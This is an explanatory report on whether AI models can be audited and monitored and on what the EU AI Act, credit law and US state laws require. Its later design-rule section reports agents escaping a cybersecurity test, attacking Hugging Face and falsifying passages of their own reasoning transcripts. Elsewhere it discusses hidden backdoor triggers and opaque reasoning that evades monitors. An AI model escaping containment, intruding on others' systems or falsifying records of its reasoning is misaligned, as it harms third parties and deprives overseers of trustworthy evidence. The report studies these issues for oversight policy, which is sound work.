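# Which AI models can be monitored and audited today, and what regulators can require

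## What the requirements ask for and what auditing a model means

Governments have begun to regulate how companies monitor their AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires the makers of certain systems to log what those systems do, to design them so that people can oversee them, and to keep collecting evidence about them after sale. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models. For decades, lenders in the United States have had to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. Critics say that nobody has the tools to make some kinds of model comply. Whether they are right depends on the kind of model, the exact wording of the law, and what "auditing" means, since people use the word for several different activities.

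### Models, systems and access

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as an applicant's income and debts into a credit score, or a stretch of text into a prediction of the next word. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets most of the numbers in the function. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, these numbers are called weights. A loan-scoring model may have a few dozen of them, and a large language model may have many billions. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes each input. These are lost afterwards unless someone stores them.

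Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which each layer lets every position in a text draw on the positions before it. A transformer produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, adds it to the text and runs again. Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is output like any other, even though it reads like an explanation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, identifies stated reasoning that does not reflect the actual computation as a known failure.

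A bank or hospital uses a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. In the agents that Syed and colleagues describe, a language model does the planning, while other components take in observations, store memories and run tools such as web search or code execution. Faults can occur in any of these parts. In one of their examples, an agent's memory brings up a previous user's health data in a new session, a fault that inspecting the model's weights would not reveal.

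Inspectors also differ in their access to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access also lets them examine the weights and activations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying a model's internals need white-box access. In practice, this limits these methods to open-weight models, which anyone can download, while the powerful models that motivate much of the work are often proprietary.

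### Audits, monitoring, interpretability and explanations

An audit examines a model or system at a given time, against a stated claim or standard. For example, an audit can confirm or refute the claim that a system approves men and women with equal records at equal rates. Live monitoring means checking a system's inputs, outputs, actions, written reasoning or internal activity while it is in use, or soon after. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company can keep retraining a model that only its own staff use, and connecting it to other systems, with no release date to prompt a new assessment. An audit done in March may therefore not describe the system in use in June.

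Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, rather than what it outputs. Auditors can draw on this research, but its results are not certified. In mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for the algorithm inside a network, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that they were not comparable because of how the researchers had run the experiments. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue that the field still lacks a standard way to audit its own experiments. A regulator who relies on such a finding would therefore have to ask who checked it.

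Explaining a single decision is a separate task, because the explanation has to suit the person receiving it. Orgad and colleagues observe that a clinician needs a rationale in terms of clinical features, while a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system performs on fairness or compliance. An inherently interpretable model, such as a points scorecard or a short decision tree, is simple enough that its formula is the explanation. A more complicated model needs a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the model computed.

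### Three questions about a refused loan

An auditor can ask three questions about any model: what it does, why it gave a particular output, and whether a particular hidden behaviour can be ruled out. The answers can differ greatly. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants and, because of her score, refuses a woman who asked for 12,000 euros.

To find out what the model does, an auditor runs 10,000 test applications through it and counts errors and approvals for each group of applicants. This requires only black-box access, and the bank passes. If a given fault never appears in 10,000 independent tests, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000 among applications like the ones tested (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of tests).

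The applicant, however, wants to know why the bank refused her, and the test results contain nothing about her. The bank can rerun her application with altered entries. It might find that she would have got the loan if her monthly debt payments had been 300 euros lower. She can use that information, but two more years in her job might also have changed the result, and neither fact shows how the network combined its inputs. The bank can also apply a post-hoc method that assigns each input a share of the score. The resulting list will probably look sensible, but that doesn't show that it is faithful to the network's computation.

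Suppose an employee tampered with the training data so that the network approves every application for one exact sum, to the cent. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. There are about 4.9 million possible sums between 1,000 and 50,000 euros, so 10,000 tests with random sums have roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting the right one. The auditor's statistical bound remains correct, since the fault is rare among ordinary applications, but it does not protect against someone who knows the trigger and can use it every time. Orgad and colleagues ask the more general question of whether black-box testing alone can find backdoors.

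If the bank uses a points scorecard instead, it can print the scorecard on one page, read the reasons for the refusal from it, and check that no row contains a magic sum, provided that the software runs only this scorecard. But a scorecard that gives points for postcodes may still turn away reliable payers from one district at twice the rate of reliable payers elsewhere, even though the reason for each refusal is clear.

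Syed and colleagues give "loan decision not auditable" as an example of opaque reasoning. The phrase seems too broad, because the bank's neural network is easy to audit for error rates and can be partly audited for the reasons behind its decisions. Such testing reveals almost nothing about whether the network has a backdoor. A demand that a model be "auditable" means little unless it specifies which question the audit must answer.

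### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which fall under Annex I. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

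Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risky situations and follow how the system operates. The Act sets a minimum for which events to log only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules do not require a record of activations, so a log of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls could satisfy the wording.

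Article 13 requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not require transparency towards the public. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances that may create risks. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no such capacity can argue that this item does not apply, but the general duty to make output interpretable remains.

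Article 14 requires human oversight, which means that the people overseeing a system can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools "available". Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life. This post-market monitoring is slower than live monitoring as defined above, because a provider could plausibly meet the requirement with periodic reviews of data from its customers.

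Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system affects them adversely and has legal or similarly significant effects. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank can often do this without describing its neural network, because both explanations concern the decision. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

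General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must evaluate the model with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Following a code of practice is one way to show compliance. Kwon and Casper identify a weakness in the code, which requires developers to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially but lets them decide what counts as material.

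Articles 12 to 14 set the same duties whether a system is a scorecard, a neural network or a language model. The amended Act does sort systems by technology in a new Annex XIV, with separate codes for symbolic systems, for machine learning on structured data, text or images, for generative AI and for emerging kinds such as agents. But these codes only determine which systems an assessment body may certify.

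### Reasons for refusing credit

The law on explanations has been applied longest in credit. The leading European case is C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The company could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which could be sufficient. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must submit the information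 to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

So the Court treated full disclosure of the mathematics as a failure to explain. It accepted instead an account of how changing an input affects the result, which a bank can produce for any model by rerunning it with the changed input.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, reasons taken from a scoring system must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the creditor must disclose the actual reasons even if their link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. But the creditor need not describe how or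 why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

These rules bind lenders whatever technology they use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers them, confirmed in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that they cover complex algorithms, with no exception for models that the lender itself cannot explain. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on a particular circular should check the Bureau's current list to see whether it is still in effect. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies even if a circular has been withdrawn.

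### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, from September 2025, is about catastrophic risk and gives no individual a right to an explanation. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest rules apply to the largest companies, which must publish a framework for managing severe risks and report on new models when they release them. According to Kwon and Casper, these companies must also review the framework every year, send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026 before its final amendments, followed the same pattern, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a register of developers.

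Commentators disagree about how much checking this involves. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either state's law, and they note that the state receives summaries of risk, not the underlying evaluation data. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Singer and colleagues also say that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. For now, a California official can compare a company's statements with each other and with incident reports, but has little means under SB 53 to test the model. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by adding annual audits, starting in 2028.

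### Which duties are in force

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules. The recitals of the Omnibus cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have started to apply.

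| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR: information about automated decisions | May 2018 |
| US credit law: specific reasons for refusal | in force for decades |
| AI Act, Article 55: models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 86: post-market monitoring, right to explanation | 2 August 2026 (formally) |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
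| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: annual audits | 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14, for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq (April 2026), in "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models".

The table uses the word "formally" because of an exemption for existing systems. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter, so they kept the Act's general starting date. But the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed date, which for Annex III systems is December 2027, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Every Annex III system in use today reached the market before the postponed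 date. On a plain reading, the woman in the loan example could not rely on Article 86 now, and she may not be able to in 2028 either if the bank doesn't significantly change its system's design. She would have to use the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

### Whether any text reaches the model's internals

None of these provisions requires anyone to explain what a network computes in its weights and activations. The AI Act comes closest in its provisions on access. National authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to assess conformity and if testing and documentation have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, the Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Neither provision mentions weights, though the second could cover them. This matters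 because a neural network's source code mostly describes its architecture and training, while its behaviour depends on the weights. A US federal bill from September 2025, which Kwon and Casper also examine, would explicitly let regulators request weights, but it would not require anyone to explain what those weights compute.

For individual credit decisions, the law requires a true statement of which facts about the applicant drove the result, but not an explanation of the mechanism that connects those facts to it. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the commentary to Regulation B requires the actual reasons. A post-hoc explanation that names the wrong inputs fails both tests, however plausible it sounds.

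The texts are much vaguer about hidden behaviours. Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect tampering with training data, "where appropriate", and Article 55 requires adversarial testing. Neither specifies how sure a provider must be that a model has no backdoor. But Article 55 refers to the state of the art, so its standard changes as tools improve. If a reliable method of searching large models for backdoors came into general use, providers of systemic-risk models would probably have to use it even if the law did not change.

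## The case that the requirements cannot be met today

People who say that AI companies cannot comply make three claims. The first is that no method recovers the full reasons for a large network's output. The second is that there is no agreed measure of explanation or oversight, so nobody can test whether a company has complied. The third is a prediction that a mandate issued now would produce paperwork or write an immature tool into law. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

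### Networks that nobody designed

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that full explanations of neural networks may never exist. He was responding to a US Senate policy document which suggested that the opacity of some systems "may be unacceptable" under existing law. Ball considers neural networks, like markets and evolution, to be "emergent orders", the economist Friedrich Hayek's notion of organised systems that nobody planned. Training finds weights that work, whether or not people can understand them. The world also contains far more information than a model's weights can hold, so the network has to compress it, and one neuron ends up responding to several unrelated concepts.

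Ball relies on Stephen Wolfram and Chris Olah for the claim that this will last. Wolfram, a scientist, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result without running it. He suspects that trained networks owe much of their success to such processes and would not have succeeded if restricted to understandable ones. Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that most of the features in a network may be too rare for researchers to resolve, and he compares them to dark matter.

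Both of these are conjectures. Ball writes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well", but he also expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, and he allows that they may become interpretable enough to satisfy auditors. Irreducibility is also a limited problem for an audit, because an auditor who wants to know how a network treats an application can run the network instead of looking for a shortcut. Olah's suggestion is more troubling, because a backdoor that responds to one exact loan sum could well depend on a rare feature, even though he regards such features as less important.

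### No agreed test of compliance

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, start from the law instead. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they examine four proposals for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they ask whether the technology to comply exists and whether a government body could run the scheme. They give three technical reasons why a rule requiring every AI system to explain its predictions would be hard to implement: existing methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, researchers disagree about the methods, and compliance may make models less accurate (though they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes this). A large platform also makes millions of predictions a day, so explaining each one could cost too much.

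For a regulator, the disagreement about methods is probably the worst of these problems. Guha and colleagues find "little consensus on the right way to measure interpretability", because the right measure depends on the data, the kind of model and the explanation someone wants. Suppose two auditors examine the bank's neural network with different methods. One reports that the applicant's debts mattered most, and the other that her short time in her job did. Without an agreed measure of faithfulness, the regulator can't tell which auditor is wrong, or whether the bank has complied.

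The other proposals need agreed standards too. Guha and colleagues warn that the criteria for registering a model may not reflect its risk, that licensing standards are hard to define without knowing how people will use the model, and that uniform criteria for auditors are hard to identify. The European Union has since provided some evidence for their view by postponing its high-risk rules and citing the delay in technical standards as a reason.

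In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) warn that human assessors, whose findings already go out of date when a developer changes a system, may be unable to keep up at all with a system that combines dozens of models, many from outside suppliers. They want software to check compliance continuously and trigger repairs. But a program can only check criteria it can compute, so automation increases the need for an agreed measure. They also say it is an open problem to verify a supplier's claims, such as those about training data, without direct access to what the claims describe.

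### Paperwork and premature standards

Guha and colleagues say that regulators who ignore these constraints risk, at best, "window dressing". They draw on earlier research that found disclosures work when people can understand, act on and verify them. People often cannot verify US food labels. Regulators cut back on random sampling, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

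The US government has also struggled to list the AI systems it uses, which is much easier than explaining what a neural network computes. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial recognition system because the agency did not classify it as AI.

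Disclosure can do harm. In several studies that Guha and colleagues cite, advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. Similarly, a refused applicant might not contest a bank's decision because the bank has given her a neat but false explanation.

These examples come from neighbouring fields, so they show how an explanation mandate could fail, but not how often it would. The worry that lawmakers would mandate immature tools is also partly speculative, though it is easy to see how they could. When Ball wrote his essay, the leading technique was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features that people can try to label. Researchers had just used it to extract tens of millions of features from large language models. A legislator who wanted a precise rule might have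 required this technique, although, as Ball noted, the features covered only a small fraction of what the networks had encoded.

The EU avoided naming a method by referring to "available" interpretation tools and the "state of the art". But this wording lets the company argue about what is sufficient, so the duty can become mere paperwork. A legislator therefore has to choose between naming a method that may turn out badly and using general language that nobody can enforce. This dilemma seems a better argument than either of the two warnings alone.

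### A theorem about complete explanations

Critics can also point to mathematical results. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour. The proof required defining each condition mathematically.

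- **Complete faithfulness** means that a fixed mechanical rule can recover from the explanation, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible output.
- **Performance** is measured by the model's surprise at the correct output. If the model gave that output a probability of one in eight, its surprise is three bits.
- **Interpretability** is replaced by shortness, since people can't take in an explanation that is too long. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits. Its code and weights are a completely faithful explanation, but reading them would take 14 years.
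- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Leaving out some small terms, they prove that on average:

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output

The inequality is easiest to understand as a fact about data compression. A faithful explanation lets anyone recompute the model's probabilities and use them to encode the correct output. The better the model predicts, the shorter the encoding. Together, the explanation and the encoding form a program that produces the output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If the task is complex and the model is good, the encoding is short, so the explanation has to be long.

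However, the theorem doesn't rule out a short explanation of the refused loan. A tiny program can print "no" whatever the application contains, so the complexity of a yes-or-no answer is close to zero and the inequality holds however short the explanation is. In general, the minimum length the theorem sets for explaining one output can't be much greater than the length of that output. The minimum becomes substantial when outputs are long or when a single explanation has to cover a great many decisions. The theorem's definition of an explanation also suits this purpose poorly, because "The network refuses this application with probability 0.97" could count as completely faithful without giving the applicant any reasons.

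It is also unclear how much the theorem requires of large language models. If the correct answers vary mostly by chance, the model's surprise may account for nearly all the complexity and leave little for the explanation. Suzuki and Wang reply that this is not true in general. But they concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real task, and that they are only hypothesizing that no short program could do what large models do. Their evidence for this hypothesis is that nobody could generate good text before large models existed.

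Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave limits on partly faithful ones to future work. So it doesn't rule out a short explanation that is nearly right. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and governments to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

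*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to explain a network's behaviour by finding circuits, which are small sets of neurons responsible for some behaviour. In a typical version of the problem, the researcher has a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that, when run alone, gives the same output as the whole network. She can't try every subset of neurons, because even 300 neurons have about 10^90 subsets.

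Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. Under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximate answer is acceptable, such as a circuit that is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one. The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers, but transformers contain these, so the results also bear on neuron-by-neuron searches in language models.

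If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. This matters for hidden behaviour because a circuit might reproduce all of the bank's ordinary decisions but leave out the neurons that detect the magic sum. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference in difficulty between the two problems to explain part of what researchers call interpretability illusions, in which a circuit looks faithful on the test data but fails on other inputs.

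Some useful questions are easy to answer. An algorithm can quickly find a circuit that reproduces an output, and one neuron whose removal breaks the circuit, if the researcher accepts that some of the circuit's neurons may be superfluous. It can also quickly find neurons that respond to one set of examples but not another. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method, which deletes components one at a time, sometimes gives interesting results because it is suited to the easier circuit problem. They write that the hardness results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks.

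### From the theorems to policy

NP-completeness describes how hard a problem is in its hardest cases, and training neural networks is hard in the same sense. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Blum and Rivest's 1992 result that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three neurons can fit a given set of examples. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove that training two-layer networks is NP-hard even when each input consists of only two numbers. Companies can still train networks with billions of weights because they need only good enough weights, not the best possible ones. Interpretability researchers may also be able to get by with good enough solutions.

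But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because a developer can find out whether training worked by testing the network on new examples, whereas a researcher with the wrong circuit may get no warning. The circuit can pass every test she thinks of. Adolfi and colleagues also take the experimental evidence as a sign that circuits are hard to find in real networks too, since current methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits.

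The critics are right that nobody can recover the full reasons for a large network's output, although this is due more to the limits of current tools than to the theorems. But the law mostly doesn't require the full reasons. The EU Court of Justice did not ask for a complete mathematical description, and US credit law requires the principal reasons. Whether lower debt payments would have got the applicant her loan is a narrow question about one model, and the bank can answer it. The objection still applies when an auditor has to rule out a hidden behaviour, because that is a question about every possible input.

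The claim that nobody has an agreed measure is much stronger, because even narrow questions need one. A regulator who asks only for the principal reasons still has to distinguish true reasons from plausible ones, and theorists have proved limits on the methods that attribute a score to its inputs. Article 14 of the AI Act also sets no test for whether an overseer understands a system well enough. But the claim does not apply to everything in these laws, since an auditor can count errors and missing log entries without settling what an explanation is.

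The prediction about paperwork is therefore plausible for duties that nobody can check, but much less so where a regulator can repeat the company's test. Guha and colleagues think the most effective disclosure may cover how well a system performs and how its developer evaluated it. A doctor deciding whether to follow a diagnostic algorithm, for example, could use its error rate for patients like hers. Guha and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, like the one for drugs. A government could require both before anyone understands the network's internals.

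## The cases for requiring inspectable systems and for requiring only what can be checked

Many people who accept much of the criticism of today's tools still want enforceable rules. Some want the systems to change through design rules, which limit what companies may build or use. Where the law calls for inspection, they think companies shouldn't use a model that nobody can inspect. Others want evidence rules, which set out what companies have to show. These would require only the evidence that current tools can produce, and would become stricter as the tools improve.

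### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for a design rule in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell which.

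Suppose the bank explains its neural network with a short decision tree that reaches the same decision on 90 per cent of applications. For about 100 of every 1,000 applicants, the tree gives reasons for a decision the network didn't make. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different inputs.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that the simple model only imitates COMPAS. The real formula might produce the same pattern from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Because the formula is secret, neither side can settle the matter. She adds that COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information, so a typing error in one of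 them could lead to someone being denied parole without anybody noticing. Defendants could check a five-row scorecard for such errors themselves.

Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would let companies sell black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Both would push companies to look for an interpretable model, which she thinks they have little reason to do now, since they profit from selling formulas that nobody else can copy.

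This partly answers the complaint that nobody agrees on how to measure faithfulness, since a scorecard leaves no gap between the explanation and the model. But the regulator now has to decide which models count as interpretable. A scorecard with 10 rows clearly counts, but one with 400 rows may not. Rudin accepts that the answer differs between fields. Deciding this still seems easier than measuring faithfulness, because the regulator can see how long a scorecard is.

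Rudin also complained that European data protection law seemed to require an explanation without requiring it to be accurate. The EU Court of Justice has since weakened that complaint by requiring companies to describe the procedure they actually applied. But the ruling also helps her case, because a bank with a scorecard can meet that standard far more easily than a bank that has to defend a post-hoc method.

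### Design rules for large networks

Nobody has a scorecard that can write software or summarise a contract, so Rudin's substitute isn't available for most of what language models do. A design rule for these models has to require a network that is easier to inspect.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) propose designing networks so that they can be inspected. Developers would build them from separable modules, limit how many unrelated concepts one unit can represent, and add "audit hooks" that keep a permanent record of internal states. A regulator could then trace a decision to the part of the network that produced it and check, for instance, whether the decision complies with discrimination law. But Sengupta and colleagues accept that these constraints reduce capability somewhat, that existing methods don't scale to the largest models, and that the tools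 and trained staff for such audits aren't widely available. They also warn of "explanation theater", convincing accounts that fail under scrutiny. If a law required such networks now, developers could comply only if further research succeeded.

A more modest design rule would protect the chain of thought, which already exists. The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They start from the incidents of 2026, in which agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

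The investigation of that attack supports their claim. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and on the message board the agents had used. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. If the agents had reasoned without writing their reasoning down, investigators would still have had the message board and a record of many actions, but much less evidence of why the agents acted. A court deciding whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would probably want that evidence.

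OpenAI also said that the monitor it uses on deployed models would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the company had been running it. This is the company's estimate of its own product's performance, so it deserves some caution. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. The agents had looked for ways to edit them, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

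### Calls to restrict opaque reasoning

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations described readable reasoning as a safety opportunity that developers could easily lose (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect how readable the reasoning is, but set no limit.

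The demands became sharper in September 2026, when journalists reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth. In *Red Alert* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, endorsed a former OpenAI researcher's view that the company seemed to be crossing one of the few red lines in AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Fortune (2026) reports that Kokotajlo wanted "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Astra is hard to monitor* that he wants to prevent a race to the bottom, "via rules if necessary".

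None of these statements contains a draft rule, and drafting one is difficult. An ordinary four-layer transformer passes its input through each layer once and then produces a token. With recurrent depth, it might run the second and third layers three times before the fourth, so the input passes through eight layers (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4) between readable tokens. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives this example, explains that the loop gives the model no more unreadable computation than an ordinary eight-layer transformer would have.

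A regulator could ban such loops outright or limit how many steps a model may take before it writes something readable. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says most technical experts seem to prefer a limit, because a 128-layer model that loops eight times is no harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model without loops. The essay moderately favours a ban, because a ban is simpler to enforce and gives everyone an obvious place to stop. It compares this to the taboo on nuclear weapons, which covers even the smallest nuclear bomb although some conventional bombs are more powerful. A limit also needs a number, but the essay identifies no agreed one, and companies don't publish how many layers their best models have.

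Researchers have begun to define what such a number would measure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on earlier work that counts the longest chain of computation between two points where people can read what the model is passing on. Readability is hard to define because a model could in principle write tokens that look like English and use them as a code. Redwood's researchers therefore ask whether a point in the computation is rooted in natural language. A chain of thought qualifies because developers train language models to predict human text, which is a reason to expect the words to keep roughly their ordinary meaning.

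An official with access to a model's design could calculate whether it complies with a depth limit, which is a great advantage over a duty to explain. But the official would also have to check the settings in use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that the number of loops could be adjustable, set low today and easily raised later, a concern that *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses. Depth is also only a proxy, since a model well below the limit may still leave the important part of its reasoning out of the text.

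### Whether design rules forbid too much

Rudin's proposal largely avoids the obvious objection to design rules, which is that they may ban the most useful systems or drive them elsewhere. Her stricter rule bans a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. She argues from experience that this is common for decisions based on tabular data, such as credit files.

A literal requirement for full inspection would exclude every language model, because nobody can fully inspect one. Supporters can narrow the rule to particular uses, so that a bank could use a language model to draft letters but not to decide who gets a loan. This would protect applicants while restricting the bank only modestly. It would not address the danger of an agent breaking out of a test environment, because that danger comes from the model's capabilities and not from a decision the law classes as high-risk.

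A ban on latent reasoning, often nicknamed "neuralese", might also give up more capability over time. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the claim that latent reasoning is strictly more powerful than written reasoning in the limit. A plausible reason is that a model writing a word has to compress thousands of internal numbers into a single token, which loses much of their content. *What is neuralese?*, however, calls the benefits dubious and the loss of monitoring very bad.

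Hardly anyone outside the companies can measure the benefit of looping. Astral Codex Ten reports a language model's estimate that doubling a model's depth by looping would gain about 0.03 of a generation (the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation), compared with about 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, but if it's roughly right, developers would lose little from a ban at present, and the best time to agree on one would be before they depend on the technique.

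A model could also behave better while becoming harder to monitor, as Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. A design rule might then keep the safer model off the market, which would be a serious drawback if anyone could establish that the model was safer. But part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its chain of thought, as Mowshowitz points out, so that evidence weakens as the model becomes harder to monitor.

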